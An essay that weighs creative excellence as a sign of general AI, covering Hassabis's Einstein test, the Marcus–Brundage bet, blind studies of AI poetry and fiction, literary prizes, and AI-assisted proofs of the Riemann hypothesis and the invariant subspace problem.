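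Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction between using an idea and coming up with it. His company's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, and he asks whether a system could have invented the game. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he says he has always considered the ability to come up with new scientific hypotheses a benchmark for AGI, and that the systems of the time clearly lacked it.

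Go is an awkward example, because nobody knows whether a single person invented it. The game is more than two thousand years old, and players may have arrived at its rules gradually. If they did, Go was a collective invention that no individual could have produced alone, and a machine that can't invent it might still match any person.

Relativity is a better example, since we know a good deal about its discoverer and what he had read. Hassabis's "Einstein test" is to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he says in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

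In Boden's terms, this is a test of psychological creativity. General relativity has been in textbooks for a century, so the theory would be new only to the machine. This helps the examiners, who already know that the theory is good and can rule out copying as long as the training data contains nothing written after 1911. But there is less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail more from a lack of text than a lack of ability.

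The 1911 cutoff also gives the system a head start, because its training data would include the work that led Einstein to general relativity. He had published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he published the idea that general relativity grew out of, which is that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, so a person in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or speeding up in empty space.

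*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), by one of Hassabis's researchers, divides reasoning into three kinds: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction comes up with a new hypothesis to explain what we see. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do Einstein's deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the leap to those assumptions. Induction couldn't have found them because there was too little experimental data, and deduction couldn't because they were its premises. If Zahavy is right, the Einstein test gives the machine part of what it can't produce itself, and an earlier cut-off, say 1904, would be more revealing.

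Zahavy also has to account for the fact that nearly everyone uses abduction. A mechanic does it when he hears a rattle and thinks of a loose heat shield. If language models couldn't do it at all, they would fail at everyday tasks, and we could show this without using relativity as the test. If they can do what the mechanic does, Zahavy has to explain why Einstein's leap is of another kind and not just much harder. One answer is that the mechanic chooses among known causes, while Einstein needed concepts that physicists didn't have. Ruthenis makes a similar ability, a mechanism for handling new concepts, the threshold of general intelligence. But Ruthenis thinks ordinary people use this mechanism to learn tic-tac-toe, so on his account too a machine could show that it has the mechanism without doing anything great.

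Passing the test wouldn't settle much either. A machine might rediscover general relativity but be unable to tell which of two cars in a photograph is bigger when one is further away, one of the weaknesses Legg listed in 2025. Hassabis presumably knows this, since he also wants an AGI to be consistent across all cognitive tasks. So his remark that success "would be AGI" makes sense only if he expects a machine capable of Einstein's discovery to be capable of everything else, or assumes it has already passed other tests.

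Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which sounds like Legg's full AGI. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Ten months earlier, his colleague Legg gave even odds that minimal AGI would exist by 2028 and expected full AGI some years later. They may have disagreed, or Legg may have since brought his own dates forward. Either way, a reader who saw only the two forecasts for "AGI" would think they matched.

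### Eight tasks out of ten

A bet made at the end of 2024 shows how easily the two standards get mixed up. It was between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and noted sceptic about current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which sets out the bet, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

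They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". Going by the order of the list, the division seems to be this:

| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
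| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert |
| 7 | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient |
| 8 | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Most proficient |
| 9 | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Most proficient |
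| 10 | Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Most proficient |

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 require creative work at the level of a major prize, with little or no human help. Since a system may fail two tasks, it can fail both of the literary ones, the books and the screenplays, and still win the bet for Brundage if it does everything else on the list, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. If it fails all three prize-level tasks, it can score at most seven, which is too few to win. The rule therefore requires success in at least one of the three, but not necessarily a literary one.

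By that standard, hardly any person is generally intelligent. A typical adult could probably follow the film and the novel and learn the video game, and so score three. The obituaries are on the ordinary list, but a later amendment requires them to match those in the *New York Times*, which most adults couldn't do. In a comment on the bet, one reader wrote that success at tasks 7 to 9 would show substantially more than AGI and verge on superintelligence.

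The list is mixed because Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays, which proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. In Legg's terms, the list combines a test for minimal AGI with a test for full AGI and applies one pass mark to both.

This isn't a problem for the bet, which only treats eight successes as strong evidence. Winning an Olympic marathon shows that someone can run, but it doesn't show that everyone else can't. It would be a problem if people used the list to decide that a system is not an AGI. AGI Society reports that Marcus referred to these criteria when he answered Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. If he meant that Astra can't be an AGI until it has done eight of the ten tasks, he was asking more of it than we ask of people. A failure at one of the first four would be a much better objection. Marcus doubted that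 AI would do well even on these, and *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

The bet allows some tailoring to each task, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage reason that nobody would expect a person to write a brilliant screenplay without ever having seen a film. People need preparation for exceptional work, so needing some doesn't make a machine narrow.

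### "Let's talk about poetry"

A machine that writes a great poem might not be generally intelligent. Great poetry seems to need knowledge of language, people, history and much else, which suggests that it is an AGI-complete task, one that only a generally intelligent machine could do. But Hofstadter mistakenly thought the same of chess.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that could would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Eighteen years later, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by examining about two hundred million positions a second. Chatbots that could talk about poetry arrived much later, and the early ones often made illegal chess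 moves.

Hofstadter based his guess on how people play chess. Strong players rely on recognising patterns on the board and don't look at many more moves than weaker players do, so he doubted that searching through moves would ever be enough. He was right about people, but a machine didn't have to play the way they do.

Poetry may be another such case. Human poets draw on love, grief and years of living among other people, but that doesn't mean a machine needs the same preparation to write equally good poems. Hofstadter also made this claim about music, arguing in the same book that a program would have to make its own way through the world and feel things to compose anything beautiful. In 1981 the composer David Cope began work on a program that imitated the styles of famous composers. In the 1990s one of its imitations of Chopin fooled much of an audience at a leading American music school,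 and Hofstadter said he was shaken. Cope's program was a weaker counterexample than Deep Blue because it imitated a style that Chopin had already invented, but it could do nothing except music.

So a machine might produce great creative work while being narrow, or have ordinary competence without producing any. Either could come first. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers a similar question. The combined answers gave even odds that a machine could write a high-school essay by 2026, work in a shop by 2031 and write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2049, and that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by about 2061.

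They therefore expected the bestseller about twelve years before human-level AI. This isn't good evidence against the belief that creative excellence comes last, because the survey's definitions ruled out the reverse order. It defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and those tasks include writing bestsellers. This is also a far higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI, which the survey didn't ask about. And a bestseller is not necessarily a great book. The survey shows at most that researchers expected commercially successful fiction to come well after several kinds of ordinary work.

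Even that order had become less clear when Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier, to 2047, and the researchers now gave a machine even odds of writing a bestseller within ten years. They expected wiring a new house to take longer, about seventeen years, though this is partly physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out. They thought solving a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize would take about twenty-seven years. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three years of the survey.

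## What blind tests of AI poetry and fiction found

Since 2024 several researchers have asked people to judge machine writing without telling them its source. These blind tests use very different standards. A poem might pass for a person's work, please general readers, satisfy experts, or equal the best that people have written. Only the last of these is creative excellence, and a neat birthday verse might meet the first two. The most famous test used ChatGPT-3.5, which is now four years old, and the newest model named in any of the studies is GPT-5, from 2025, so the studies don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 write.

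### Passing for a human poet

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the famous test in 2024 under the title "AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably". They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it produced for each, regardless of quality. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people then read ten poems each, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and said which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

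With more than 16,000 answers, that shortfall is too large to be due to chance. Readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But they can't have noticed much, because reversing every answer would have made them right only 53.4 per cent of the time.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the poems are easy to tell apart. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) observes that ChatGPT wrote almost everything in rhyming four-line stanzas with a regular beat, even when it was supposed to imitate Walt Whitman or Allen Ginsberg, who are famous for free verse. He proposes a crude rule that classes a poem as machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88 per cent of the time on both the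 human and the machine poems, and five of the six human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's own sonnets. Some of ChatGPT's poems were wholly or partly copied. One was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and another began with a whole stanza of Emily Dickinson.

So the poems were indistinguishable only to these readers. Davis expects that people would have scored very well if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind. Participants did not need to know about poetry, and 90.4 per cent read it a few times a year at most. Those who reported more experience did no better, though the study may have included too few serious readers to show a difference. Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog who has a master's degree in experimental poetics, took a quiz based on the study and got every poem right with little effort. But a commenter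 who claimed to know nothing about poetry got eight out of ten, mostly by reading the poems aloud and listening for a beat that felt wrong.

GPT-4, a later model, passed for human more often when it had more human work to copy. In *The Pen and the Processor*, a Harvard master's thesis, the novelist Béchard (2025) showed people a human poem beside one by GPT-4 and asked which was the machine's. In one version of the test, GPT-4 had closely imitated the whole human poem. In another, it had followed detailed instructions derived from the poem. In the third, it had been given only the approximate length and the subject, in six words or fewer. Between 40 and 50 people took each version. They identified GPT-4's poem most often in the third version. When GPT-4 had imitated the whole poem, they mistook the human poem for the machine's more often than not.

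One of the human poems, "The Deserted House", contains the lines "There's no smoke in the chimney, / And the rain beats on the floor". GPT-4's poem, written from only a summary of the subject, begins "An abandoned house stands alone in despair". The human poet lets us infer that the house is empty, while GPT-4's line states it and adds the feeling we are supposed to have.

Imitation may give a model a substitute for the experiences and concerns that shape a human poet's work, as Béchard argues, but it also gives the model someone else's subject, images and order of ideas. A person had already made most of the important decisions in the GPT-4 poems that passed best as human work.

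### Pleasing general readers

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people rated poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery think this is partly because its poems were easier to understand. Participants in the first experiment, when explaining their guesses, wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's. People who seldom read poetry may have little patience for a poem that needs several readings and mistake its difficulty for a machine's incoherence.

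Davis agrees with this explanation, and adds that preferring a cheery, shallow poem can be reasonable. But he thinks the choice of poets exaggerated the effect. T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath did not write for a mass audience, and he suspects that readers would have liked Longfellow, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more. If he is right, the experiment compared hard poems with easy ones as much as it compared human poems with AI ones.

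Readers preferred weaker poems long before computers wrote any. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, and one dismissed a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins with only "Pish-posh!" Some praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, which one student compared to Keats.

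Good poems don't have to be difficult. Jessica suggests that the best poetry subverts ordinary language, which is the opposite of what a program trained to predict the next word should do. One of her readers replied that Philip Larkin's poems are conventional in structure and still incredibly moving. At least when the judges are general readers, a great poem that is easy to read would be a fairer comparison for ChatGPT's work than a difficult one.

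The largest recent test was a quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cites this result in a revised version. According to the newspaper's description of the quiz, which appears in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the AI chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version. As in Béchard's closest imitations, it started from something a good writer had already worked out. The samples were also short, so readers could notice a clumsy sentence but couldn't judge whether the writer could keep a story going for three hundred pages.

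In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read doubts that such quizzes measure preference at all. When researchers label the texts, people consistently prefer the one labelled human, even if the label is false. He argues that readers in a blind quiz may therefore guess from the style which passage is human and then prefer that one. If he is right, the 54 per cent measures how closely AI matches people's current idea of human writing, and it should change as they learn to recognise AI's habits. His example is the em dash, which few people minded five years ago but which now arouses suspicion.

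The simpler explanation that slightly more readers liked the AI's prose fits the result equally well. Asking people which passage they prefer, without mentioning AI, could separate the two explanations. It would also help to know what readers do once they learn which passage the AI wrote, since people who buy a novel usually know, or think they know, that a person wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their blind study can't show this, and that a low enough price might win over readers who would rather have a human author.

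### Satisfying experts

Experts have been much harder to please. *POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026) collected 203 English poems from the past two centuries, all in fixed forms such as the sonnet, ballad and villanelle. It gave 30 language models, all from early 2025 or before, the form, metre, rhyme scheme and theme of each poem and asked them to write a new one, which produced 6,090 machine poems.

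POEMetric scores a poem from 1 to 5 on ten measures. Two are for following the instructions on form and theme, which the best models did well. The table gives average scores on the other eight for the human poems and for DeepSeek-R1, the model that scored highest for overall quality. The judge was another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Measure | Human poems | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
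| Varied vocabulary | 3.82 | 3.85 |
| Creativity | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| Idiosyncrasy | 3.95 | 2.17 |
| Emotional resonance | 4.06 | 3.53 |
| Imagery | 4.49 | 4.30 |
| Literary devices | 4.67 | 4.38 |
| Overall quality | 4.22 | 3.20 |
| Seems to be by a person | 4.28 | 1.86 |

DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human poets on techniques a textbook can teach, such as imagery and metaphor, but was far behind on idiosyncrasy, meaning signs of a particular person's habits and experiences.

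There are good reasons to distrust a model as a judge of poetry. Gemini recognised 80 of the 203 human poems, sometimes reciting the original, so the test was hardly blind for those poems and its scores may have reflected their reputations. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. In a pilot study, human experts gave poems an average of 2.43 for overall quality, with widely varying marks. GPT-4o averaged 3.69 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.26, and each gave nearly every poem about the same mark. Li and colleagues chose Gemini because it agreed best with the experts, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was still only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They note that two human reviewers agreed about as well in a study of another kind of reviewing.

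The main result doesn't depend on Gemini, because seven human experts, including poets and professors, found almost the same gap. They read a sample of 58 poems, 13 of them by people, and scored more strictly than Gemini, averaging 3.46 for the human poems and 2.40 for DeepSeek-R1's. They recognised only one of the human poems, so the poems' fame can't explain much of the gap. But their survey asked after each poem whether a person had written it, so Read's worry also applies to the experts, who may have marked down poems they thought a machine had written.

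The cognitive scientist and poet Keith Holyoak tried a newer model on a much smaller scale. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) describes writing a poem prompted by the words of a dying prince in a television drama, who speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for "a few golden specks of happiness". Holyoak's family home had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift the ruins for valuables. The poem took him three and a half months. He was stuck until he saw sea grass swaying off a Swedish island, which led him to mix formal stanzas with short fragments of memory. He then gave GPT-5 the same quotation and asked for a poem of the same length, which it wrote in less than half a minute.

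Two poets who didn't know which poem was which both identified GPT-5's. One called it "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the other a "closed system of platitudes". The poem consisted mostly of four-line stanzas in rhyming couplets, a habit Davis had also found in ChatGPT-3.5. But Holyoak chose the occasion, wrote the other poem and asked GPT-5 only once, without suggesting a form or a revision. The comparison is therefore a good illustration of what GPT-5 did by default but weak evidence about the best it could do.

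GPT-5 interpreted poetry better than it wrote it. Holyoak asked it to interpret a poem he had written that had never been online, and he found nothing to dispute in its analysis. Turing's examiner tests a similar ability when he asks about Shakespeare's sonnet.

### Training on one author

Chakrabarty and colleagues found a way to change the experts' minds about fiction and literary non-fiction. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

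The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut the books into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the human writers were emulating out of the training data so that the model couldn't repeat them from memory.

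The study reports its results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than the underlying preferences. An odds ratio of 8.16 for style, for example, means that the experts chose the AI passage 74 per cent of the time. Converted in this way, the results are:

| AI passage chosen | Experts, quality | Experts, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
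| Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

When the AI was given only instructions, the experts strongly preferred the human passages for quality, while the general readers mildly preferred the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's, though the experts by a smaller margin. General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better, so their averages combine very different tastes.

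Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing stylistic flaws. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages from the ordinary models but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés accounted for part of the experts' original dislike. Some of what experts disliked in AI prose in 2024 was therefore a house style that fine-tuning could remove for a median of $81 per author. This seriously weakens the argument that the experts' earlier verdict proved language models can't write well.

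It is much weaker evidence of creative excellence. The experts compared the AI with talented students who were imitating someone else for $75 a passage. Nobody had to choose between the AI's imitation of Han Kang and her own writing. The researchers also supplied the content, and the AI, like David Cope's program when it imitated Chopin, worked in styles that other people had invented. The comparison did not test whether a model can develop a voice as distinctive as Han Kang's without a writer like her to learn from. A 450-word passage is also too short to show much about plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time could not yet sustain a long narrative without help.

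### What literary prizes add

Prize juries usually judge complete works, and some have rewarded writing that involved AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists several cases. The most striking is the 2026 Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for short fiction that allows AI use. The organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

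However, the winners used AI in very different ways, so "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a single word to a first draft. The top prize went to "Genome Tower", whose author apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Another winner, En Shijima, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". A third, Rino Takinouchi, started with material from ChatGPT, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic and changed the ending.

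An older case shows how much the people involved can contribute. In 2021 Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry went to a collection under the name Liza Gennart, a version of GPT-2 that Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák had trained on 2,108 Slovak works. They chose which of its poems to publish and lightly edited them. GPT-2 is far weaker than ChatGPT, and when Béchard included ordinary GPT-2 poems in his tests, readers spotted them more easily than any of GPT-4's. Since a book from such a model can win a national prize, winning one doesn't show how good a poet the model is by itself.

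Prizes for supposedly human work aren't a reliable guide either, because nobody can be sure how many winners secretly used AI. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the 2026 Caine Prize, faced allegations that AI had written his work, and was cleared. Several other awards had similar disputes that year, and all the accused authors were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias and the reliability of AI detectors. Detectors can also miss AI text, as they did with nearly all of the fine-tuned passages.

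A new French prize avoids this problem because it is openly for machine-made novels. Dancey-Downs argues in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that it sends exactly the wrong message while publishers are dropping authors accused of using AI. Because only machine-made novels compete, the prize can't show how the winner compares with the work of a good human novelist.

### One great poem

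An average score is weak evidence of whether a system can write one great poem. Suppose a system writes a great poem once in every thousand attempts and dull ones the rest of the time. If it answered POEMetric's 203 prompts, the chance of getting even one great poem would be only about 18 per cent. If one great poem scored 5 and the rest scored 3, it would raise the average by about a hundredth of a point. A human poet with the same record might well appear in anthologies, since people remember poets for their best work.

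The poetry tests also put the machines at a disadvantage in one respect. Porter and Machery used ChatGPT's first five attempts, and POEMetric used one poem per prompt. Editors had already selected the human poems, and many of those poems had been read for generations. The tests therefore compared a machine's typical work with selected human work, while for the Slovak prize, two people had selected the machine's work that was judged.

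If a machine writes a thousand poems and a critic picks out the great one, it is hard to say how much credit the critic deserves. Picking one poem out of a thousand takes about as much information as answering ten yes-or-no questions, far less than writing a poem takes, but that information might make the whole difference between a great poem and a dull one. Human poets make this selection themselves when they throw away drafts, so a machine that needs someone else to do it lacks part of a poet's ability.

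GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost every poem the same mark in POEMetric's pilot study, so the models of early 2025 would probably have been bad at picking their own best poem out of a thousand. Newer models may be better at judging poems. A fair test would let a system draft and revise without a time limit and then submit one poem of its own choice. Expert readers would compare it with unpublished poems that leading poets had chosen from their own work in the same way, and nobody would mention AI to the readers until they had finished.

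Holyoak would not accept even that as a test of art. He compares a work of art to a footprint, which only a foot can make. A mark of the same shape made by anything else is a fake, and he thinks AI art will always be fake in this sense because no feeling or experience lies behind it. Blind tests can't prove him wrong, because they hide where a poem came from. His standard, like Jefferson's, concerns a poem's origin and not its quality, so a machine could fail it and still meet the main definitions of AGI.

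## Creative work that can be checked and creative work that cannot

Nobody applies Holyoak's footprint test to mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author felt, and a computer can often check it. If mathematicians have already agreed that a problem is important, a machine that solves it has done excellent creative work, and we can know this within days, as happened twice in the last weeks of 2026.

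### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians can extend to every complex number except 1. He guessed that it equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½. These zeros control how far the standard estimate of the number of primes can go wrong. If Riemann was right, the error for the primes below x grows hardly faster than the square root of x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263.

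On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that he and Claude had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the day after the announcement all 175,187 files had compiled, a second, independently written checker had found no errors, and the proof had been shown to assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

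*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a short note in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians had long since proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses repeated roots. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting a double root twice, a triple root three times and so on. If someone constructs a polynomial of degree d with a root of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N × m is at most d, so N is at most d/m. For a given d, a higher multiplicity puts a tighter limit on N. The usual test for a repeated root is to differentiate the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 7.

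Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting for whole numbers. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". The new argument replaces multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

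A human expert chose the direction, and Claude found much of what made it work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

### The invariant subspace problem

The second result needed much less help. When a globe spins, every point moves except those on the axis, so the rotation maps the axis to itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line to itself, which helps mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces. With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such line. For example, one transformation moves every entry of an endless list one place to the right and puts a zero at the front.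 It maps no line to itself, but it turns lists that begin with zero into lists that begin with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

The problem was whether every bounded linear transformation has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed transformations that have none, but on spaces without the geometry of angles found in Hilbert space, so the question stayed open for Hilbert space.

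On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert space, found by an internal Claude model. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the company's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation, and that the Lean version passed three separate proof checkers. The Lean version is only 3,753 lines long. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a walkthrough for human readers. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove that no such counterexample exists, so both must be wrong.

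### Excellence before competence

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In the week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one around 2035. When the proof was announced, the best public models still couldn't do Epoch AI's office work to the standard it sets for its employees, and GPT-6 Astra had failed most of the tasks in a test of workplace automation. AI had therefore achieved creative excellence in one field before ordinary competence in others.

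The internal model Anthropic used for the invariant subspace problem may be much better at office work than any model on sale. But that would restore the expected order only if it could do nearly everything people typically do, in which case Anthropic would have an unreleased minimal AGI.

AI companies announce their successes, so the famous problems AI has solved may just be the ones that happened to suit it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this was a reasonable doubt about earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis result, because people had for decades named that problem as the sign to watch for.

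Legg puts minimal AGI before full AGI, and full AGI can't come first because it includes everything that minimal AGI requires. But an AI system can still produce a single exceptional achievement before it reaches minimal AGI.

### What a proof checker makes possible

The likeliest explanation for this order is that computers can check proofs. Developers can use a checker to train a model in four steps:

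1. The model writes many attempts at a problem.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, which is 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.
3. Training adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the successful attempts becomes more likely.
4. The improved model moves on to harder problems, and the cycle repeats without anyone having to read the attempts.

This works for programming too, with a set of tests in place of the proof checker.

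The second step depends on the checker being reliable. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in every thousand attempts. In five thousand attempts, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. If the checker were replaced by a judge who wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a hundred, the judge would accept about ten bad attempts for every good one, and training would reinforce whatever those ten have in common.

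The third step doesn't help when every attempt fails, because all the attempts get zero and the model learns nothing about which was closest. A model could not have learned to prove the Riemann hypothesis just by trying it over and over. It had to learn on easier problems first. It also helps that the computer can check the small parts of a long proof separately. Rubinstein's second checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the Riemann proof depends.

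Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, and that AI may solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because nobody can give a model a million attempts at planning a wedding and a reliable verdict on each. A wedding takes months to plan and happens once, and the guests may disagree about whether it was a success. Much office work is similar, which may be why AI has improved at it more slowly.

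Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a certain statement. Someone still has to check that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. *Go Check Yourself* therefore expanded every definition in the invariant subspace theorem to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert space.

Lean also can't check whether a proof helps anyone understand the subject. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Claude's written draft of the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages and that Alpöge held it back as "slop". Cutts compares the traditional mathematician to a telescope and an astronomer in one, and thinks AI is separating the two. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett,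 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein's unfinished guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

The Riemann proof has so far failed as an explanation. Badea's walkthrough suggests that this isn't true of AI proofs in general, but training with a checker rewards a valid proof whether or not anyone can follow it.

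### Is it only search?

Some people would say none of this is creative. The neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. Deep Blue searched the tree of chess moves more deeply than any person could, and an AI trained on the literature of every field can search more widely. As far as mathematicians can tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

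The description is fair, but it fits human mathematicians equally well, since their theorems also follow from the axioms. Brute force is also unlikely to have been enough, because the tree is so large. With only ten options at each step, a hundred-step proof is one of 10^100 possible paths, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A successful search has to ignore nearly all of them. When a person knows which few to try, we call it insight, and Claude's chain of √X theta lifts looks like an example.

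Zador's own data support this reply. He mapped five proofs written in Lean onto 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the other four, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. In March Tao had said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. The proof may have supplied such a connection. The map is only rough evidence, because Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, produced it automatically, largely from the names of files and results.

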